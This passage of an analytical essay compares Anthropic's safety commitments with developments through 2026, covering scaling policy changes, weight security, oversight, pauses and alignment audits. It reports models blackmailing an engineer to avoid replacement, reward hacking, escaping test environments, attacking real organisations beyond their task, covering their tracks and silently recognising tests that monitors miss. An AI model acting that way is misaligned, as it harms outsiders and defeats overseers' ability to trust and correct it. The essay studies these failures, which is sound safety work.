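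Anthropic supplied some support for that last point a month later. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in writing. One round of testing had also finished three days late. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it rewrote the policy to be more flexible. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records what followed:

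| Version | Date | Changes that bear on Bowman's goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with safety levels and a promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | ASLs refer to sets of safeguards and no longer to models; a case that a model is far from the danger thresholds replaces fixed tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes sophisticated insiders and those a state has compromised |
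| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the unilateral promise to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New wording for the automated-research threshold; fewer staff see fully unredacted risk reports |

Version 2.1 went directly against Bowman's goal of having strong tests for ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. He had wanted them that early because good tests take many attempts to build. Anthropic replied, in effect, that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels.

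The ambiguity that aysja predicted had also appeared by February 2026. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and took more subjective judgment than it liked. The doubt did not lead to a pause, but it did lead Anthropic to publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

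Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the promise itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It therefore separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

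Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the overall pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It may also pause in other cases.

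Anthropic now uses the safety levels only to describe protections already in place, such as ASL-3. For future models, it sets out the argument a developer should be able to make, without listing required controls. This extends Bowman's expectation that safety cases would replace detailed criteria at ASL-4.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any lab worthless. According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company had more success in influencing the industry, as Bowman had hoped, than in keeping its promise. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces laws in California,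 New York and the European Union partly to these frameworks.

A sceptic in charge of version 3.4 of the policy could follow every rule without ever slowing down. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway. But the sceptic would find it harder to hide what they were doing, because Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. At least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and roughly once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures. The current policy does less than the one aysja criticised to make a developer behave safely,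 but more to expose a failure, so it passes only the easier half of Bowman's test.

Greenblatt had recommended something like this in 2024. He thought Anthropic could amend the RSP with almost no downside whenever the policy might force a needless pause, so he preferred that the company make a procedural promise to explain its tests in advance and tell the public when it departed from them.

### Protecting the weights

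A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Bowman wanted protection to rise with each level. ASL-3 security would not go far beyond good industry practice. At ASL-4, which he thought early TAI would require, Anthropic should be able to resist everyone except the most sophisticated state attackers. He considered this roughly the most it could do without badly hampering research. ASL-5 would require withstanding a top-priority attack by the most advanced states. That would probably involve air gaps, which physically separate computers from outside networks, and would make most researchers' work much harder.

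Greenblatt thought the strongest protection was needed one level earlier. Once AI makes researchers more than five times as productive, he argued, a stolen copy could let another state speed up its own AI research, and Bowman expected the weights to be among the most sought-after resources in history. Greenblatt read Bowman's ASL-4 as about SL4 on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND, which means withstanding routine attacks by states. He wanted SL5, which also withstands their top-priority attacks, and something stronger within a year. He considered this the most important thing to get right if TAI came soon. He accepted that the cost would be huge, because a company cannot sell public access to a model on fully isolated computers.

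Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 controls in October 2024. Access to the weights would be temporary and require authorisation from several people. Fake weights would bait intruders, and specialists would sweep offices for listening devices. Version 2.2 then narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it.

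For more dangerous models, Anthropic no longer promises any particular level of security. It names SL4 only in its recommendations to the industry, as a likely requirement for such models, including those that automate AI research, for which Greenblatt wanted SL5. It also recommends that developers be able to argue that stealing the weights would not let even teams backed by top-tier states do much more harm, which is somewhat stricter than the SL4 label implies. Anthropic itself plans to fund "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security, which it had started by April 2026, and to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for threats. Research does not protect weights until it produces results, so Greenblatt's objection applies more strongly now than it did to Bowman's proposal.

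### Who checks Anthropic?

Bowman borrowed a model of oversight with three lines of defence. The first is the teams that build the safeguards. The second is a compliance team and an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which look for flaws in any important safety claim and must separately approve major decisions. He worried about how the stress-testers could stay close enough to daily work to understand it without becoming part of what they were judging. The third is the board, which has the final say and is supported by outside partners and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors.

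One commenter called it misleading to describe the board as independent, because it then consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person. Another answered that from November 2024 the Trust would be entitled to choose three of the five directors. But the Trust had been slow to use its powers, waiting until May 2024 to fill a seat it had gained the previous autumn. Greenblatt doubted that a majority chosen by the Trust would make the board independent, because he expected Anthropic's leaders to win over any directors who lacked well-developed views on AI safety.

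Bowman also wrote that the most urgent safety problem Anthropic could not directly solve was the lack of trusted outside organisations able to judge its decisions. He thought they should be so widely respected that a developer would look suspicious if it avoided them, and that Anthropic could commit to deferring to them. Without them, he found it hard to see how the RSP could pass the LeCun Test. He believed conflicts of interest left Anthropic little room to help create them. Greenblatt disagreed, and suggested that the company give outsiders better access to its models and steer some job applicants towards independent evaluators.

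Two years later, on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the non-profit evaluator, had access much like that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Amodei wants governments to require the same of every leading developer, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, recommended similar steps.

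METR has shown some independence. According to Mowshowitz, it questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. But it cannot block a model, and Anthropic has not promised to defer to its conclusions. The reviewers in version 3.4 likewise only comment on the company's decisions. Anthropic shares Bowman's aim, writing there that independent bodies should ideally determine which safety arguments are good enough, but for now the chief executive still decides.

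### Stopping

Bowman wanted Anthropic to be able to stop developing and deploying frontier models until it had adequate safeguards, with no guarantee of when that would be. A pause could threaten the company's survival, but he thought that planning for one in advance, financially and technically, might allow Anthropic to recover.

Greenblatt wanted the company to prepare more seriously for being unable to make its models reasonably safe, by planning either for its own destruction or for proceeding below a reasonable safety standard. He suggested that this standard be a risk of AI takeover under 1% over the model's lifetime. The 2026 rewrite of the RSP is, in substance, a version of the second plan. In June 2026, in "When AI builds itself", Anthropic called for the industry to be ready for a coordinated slowdown. But Fortune (2026) reported that it would support a pause only if several well-resourced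 labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* explains that a company that stopped alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

Anthropic has nevertheless held back on its own. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The Council on Foreign Relations said the model could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities. Anthropic let selected organisations use it to secure their systems, and in June released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. "The Checklist" similarly recommends releasing dangerous systems to heavily vetted partners first when the safeguards are in doubt. In October the company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations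 after models took unintended actions on real websites. In November Amodei disclosed a training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

OpenAI's pauses went further in one respect, because they stopped work on its most capable models altogether. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was halting some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its report *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. These pauses show that a leading developer can halt a frontier programme and survive, but they were short, and OpenAI could restart once it had fixed a known fault. Neither company has yet had to stop without knowing when, or whether, it could restart, which was the case Bowman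 wanted Anthropic to prepare for.

### AI welfare

Two of Bowman's goals concerned the welfare of AI systems. In Chapter 1, he wanted Anthropic to set up at least a small programme, take cheap steps that seemed clearly good, and cautiously try out formal policies. He thought a company that waited until the question became pressing would be unlikely to find a defensible answer. By Chapter 2, AI systems might have long-term plans, social relationships and at least the appearance of emotions, and companies would run them in huge numbers. Bowman thought welfare would then be a major priority, but that Anthropic should not make concessions that undermined safety or left it unable to compete.

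Zach Stein-Perlman, a frequent critic of AI companies' safety practices, feared that Anthropic would treat welfare like a carbon offset, as a way to avoid blame for harm it caused. He accepted measures that took little money or staff time, but he thought that what happens to AI systems over the very long run matters vastly more than any suffering in one company's products. He argued that spending more to reduce that suffering would make Anthropic less competitive and slightly less safe, which would raise the risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt would have given welfare perhaps 2.5% of the company's resources.

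Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic, agreed that nobody should accept more risk of a permanent catastrophe for the sake of near-term welfare. He argued that the two goals often coincide, because models learn from training data that shows how other AI systems behave and how people treat them. Stein-Perlman called this a good point but doubted that the best measures for the present would also be best for the distant future. He added that, as far as he remembered, no published list of the possible long-term benefits of near-term measures included this effect on training data.

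Anthropic has followed the Chapter 1 goal fairly closely, and Bowman's own group now works on welfare as well as alignment. In August 2025 the company let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as Business Standard reported. The ban covers only extreme cases, and the company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. These measures require little of the company, so the sacrifice that worried Stein-Perlman has not happened. A conflict would arise if a precaution Anthropic considered necessary for safety also seemed to harm the models.

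## Catching and fixing misalignment: bumpers and audits, 2025 and 2026

Bowman's plan in "The Checklist" has human-level AI systems do much of the safety research, which leaves open how to align those systems. He gave his answer in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. It concerns early AGI, his term for systems at about the level of human experts in at least some key fields. He thought models that could automate much of AI research might be only a couple of years away, and he doubted that anyone would understand alignment well enough by then to know in advance whether an attempt would work. He therefore proposed accepting trial and error and setting up as many ways as possible to notice the errors. He called these checks bumpers, after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters.

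### A loop of training and testing

Bowman's plan has seven steps:

1. Developers start with a pretrained model.
2. They fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest, using today's methods.
3. At several points along the way they run alignment audits, which are systematic searches for hidden goals or bad tendencies, with many methods in parallel.
4. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they quickly look for the approximate cause.
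5. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again, using what they have learned.
6. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.
7. They release the model gradually, inside the company and outside, and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to step 4.

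Bowman thought no single check would be reliable enough, but he expected half a dozen, each built to the standard of a major product, to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in a plausible early AGI system. To get past them all, a system would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal workings, and distinguish real opportunities for harm from many staged ones.

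The plan depends on Bowman's hypothesis that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time, though perhaps only after release. He made three further claims to argue that developers should prioritize the plan. Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model, so checks are necessary. Existing methods can probably align an early AGI system, at least under ideal conditions, so it makes sense to try again after a failure. And alignment theory will not advance fast enough to make the checks unnecessary.

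His main evidence was that thorough testing could plausibly have caught almost every naturally misaligned model he knew of. Most failures seemed to come from understandable mistakes in training. For instance, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 had found reward hacking on coding tasks, which Anthropic then reduced but did not eliminate.

Anthropic has since provided a clearer example of the rewind step. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the company noticed Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from an earlier version.

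Bowman conceded that his plan largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, though in 2024 he had hoped that interpretability might one day supply something close to a proof. Warning signs can be ambiguous, and each retry may waste an expensive training run. He expected the plan's main assumptions to start failing beyond early AGI, because existing methods may not align a superhuman system and it might evade checks in ways no human tester would think of. For that stage he fell back on the plan in "The Checklist".

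### How many checks are enough?

Passing the tests also becomes weaker evidence of alignment when testing is repeated. Developers who retrain until a model passes may end up with an aligned model, or with a misaligned one that happens to pass every check. This risk depends heavily on the number of checks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each check misses 30% of misaligned models, that the checks fail independently, and that every training attempt produces a misaligned model. With k checks, the chance that a misaligned model passes a single round is 0.3^k. The chance that at least one passes in n rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.3^k)^n.

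| Chance that a misaligned model gets through | Two checks | Six checks |
|---|---|---|
| In one round | 9% | 0.07% |
| In 20 rounds | 85% | about 1.5% |
| In 1,000 rounds | almost certain | 52% |

Bowman wrote that with only two or three bumpers, even a handful of rounds could lead to failure, which fits the table. He also thought developers could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without much weakening the bumpers if they had excellent versions of all of them. That would take better checks than the illustration's. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 rounds, each of six independent checks could miss no more than about one misaligned model in seven. But the illustration is deliberately harsh, because Bowman expected the loop to produce an aligned model after a fairly small number of rounds.

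Independence matters more than the number of checks. Suppose each check still misses 30% of misaligned models, but 5% of those models get past all six checks for a shared reason, such as recognising tests. A misaligned model then has about a 5% chance of passing one round, instead of 0.07%, and the chance that at least one passes within 20 rounds is about 64%. A seventh check with the same weakness would hardly help. Retraining makes this worse if it favours models that can exploit the shared weakness, because the odds of passing then rise from one round to the next. Bowman described his bumpers only as "largely" independent, and he wanted red teams to build deliberately misaligned models that try to pass every check. He noted that a red team's success would reveal a real gap, but its failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because models can be misaligned in so many ways.

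### Finding a planted goal

Anthropic had run a first exercise of this kind shortly before. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes it, and Bowman was one of the paper's many authors. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. It was to get high scores from the reward model, the software that scores answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken. They first trained the model on invented documents about such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents.

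Four teams that did not know the goal then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways and used interpretability tools that identify concepts in its internal activity.

Bowman used this result to support his detection hypothesis, though he admitted that the circumstances were relatively favourable. The teams knew there was something to find, and the goal came from documents that they could search for. A goal that arose by accident might not be traceable to any such documents. The result is better evidence that access matters, since it suggests that outside auditors who can only chat with a model may miss what insiders would find.

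Such audits take skilled people days, so Anthropic automated part of the work. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool that Bowman helped to develop. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed. An "auditor" model then acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. The auditor can change its approach as it goes, or go back and try a different one. A "judge" model reads the resulting transcripts and scores them for deception and other bad behaviour, so people need to read only the most worrying ones.

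Petri lets researchers try hundreds of situations with little effort and without touching real systems. But it can find only the behavior that its seeds and auditor bring out, and the model under test may notice that the situation is fake. If the auditor and judge are closely related to that model, they may also share its blind spots, which would make Petri less independent of other checks than it looks.

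### Publishing what the audits find

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was the first to include a detailed alignment assessment. It reported no sign of systematic deception or coherent hidden goals in Opus 4, but many alarming behaviours in contrived situations. In one test, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement shared its values. Early versions had also been too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever deployed them. Anthropic traced this partly to a training dataset it had accidentally left out, and largely fixed the problem before release.

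Another finding caused the biggest public row. Bowman posted that if Opus 4 thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators or try to lock the user out of computer systems. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic had built a model to inform on its customers. Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context. He explained that the behaviour was not a feature and appeared only in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

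The critics were wrong about Anthropic's intentions but had reason to worry about the behaviour, because a model can make a false accusation, which could do serious harm. The behaviour was also misalignment in Bowman's narrow sense, since the developers had not intended it. Bowman wanted Anthropic's published findings to leave no important surprises about how a model behaves. The system card met that aim here because it described the test conditions that his short post had left out.

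### Best-aligned and riskiest

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but probably also posed the greatest alignment risk of any of its models. Both can be true because risk depends on how much damage a model can do as well as how often it misbehaves. People also give a more capable model harder work and less supervision. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often as its predecessor but each lapse does 20 times as much harm, the expected harm doubles.

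Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concluded that Mythos Preview did not have dangerous coherent goals. The company had seen it take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had, in rare cases, tried to cover their tracks. In one test an early version escaped a restricted computing environment, as its testers had asked, and then took further steps they had not asked for. Anthropic did not think this tendency implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm.

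Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned how far the assessment could support such conclusions. Anthropic had argued that if the model had been coherently misaligned, its tests would probably have caught it. The value of a pass depends on how likely the tests are to do so. If one model in ten were coherently misaligned and the assessment caught half of those, a model that passed would still have about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If the assessment caught 99%, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Redwood added that the answer mattered little yet, because it considered models at this level unlikely to cause a catastrophe either way.

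There was some reason to doubt a high catch rate. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, according to interpretability tools, Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed this, which shows the value of different kinds of checks. The finding also makes the behavioural tests less reliable, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's verdict on this model but thought that a model would pass every test if it ever learned certain fairly simple strategies in training.

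Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more basic objection. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower people, and that such tests cannot show how it will behave once it is strong enough, so alignment has to work the first time an AI is that strong. Bowman conceded much of this when he limited his plan to early AGI. He and Soares still disagree about whether systems that pass the bumpers can be trusted to help align their successors, and no assessment of Mythos Preview could settle that.

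Evidence about current models gives some support to both sides. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed cases of four frontier models sabotaging safety research when they worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that on very hard tasks, models often produce extremely misleading work and make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. The post is based mainly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and describes no clear, deliberate lies. A model with these faults could spoil safety research without any secret plan to do so.

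### The incidents of 2026

That summer, real incidents tested the detection hypothesis. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside company had built the exercises and told the models they had no internet access, but had mistakenly left the connection open.

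The search had missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which dated from January. It then scanned some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. On 9 September it published an alignment assessment, which examined three of the incidents in depth:

| Model | What happened | What Anthropic judged misaligned | Would its offline monitor have flagged it? |
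|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Ignored strong evidence that its targets were real, and acted recklessly | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records | Knew the company was real but never checked that it was allowed to attack it | Yes |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped on realising it was real | Misread the evidence in favour of carrying on | Yes, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

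In July Anthropic had called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September it thought it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged that the systems were real following only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might be doing harm but did not change its behaviour significantly. It mostly stopped only when told outright that a system was real.

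UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 had taken actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected to the test.

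Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed that case for AISI in simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Its invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed it to continue. The researchers called this motivated reasoning, probably to help it finish the task.

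Bowman's detection hypothesis still holds if taken literally. The incidents caused real but not catastrophic harm, and known techniques exposed the misalignment once researchers looked in the right place. But the bumpers performed much worse than he had hoped. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed real and simulated features and had no permitted solution. The first signs came from another company's disclosure and from AISI's network security, and one incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

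The checks were also less independent than the plan requires. When Anthropic ran its offline monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about half when the model's reasoning was removed. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its actions fails whenever that account is wrong, and Anthropic's own first reading in July failed in the same way.

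The company found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight, so the incidents do not confirm Soares's fears of an AI that turns on people. They do support Redwood's doubts about how much a clean assessment proves. They also mean that Bowman's aim of no important surprises was not met. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both faults, but nobody reading them would have expected this severity.

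Fixing the problem was also harder than one would expect from the loop, and Anthropic found no single root cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not proceed. The version without those tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation, and staff found that version much more usable. The worse result was the kind of ambiguous warning sign that Bowman had worried about, but Anthropic released the more usable version. It now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

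Later models behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri to run 100 other scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Opus 5 and 0% for Opus 5.5. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged the October lapses on real websites significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

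Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of this improvement reflects better alignment rather than a better ability to recognise tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the AISI scenarios, and the newer Claude models raised it far more often.
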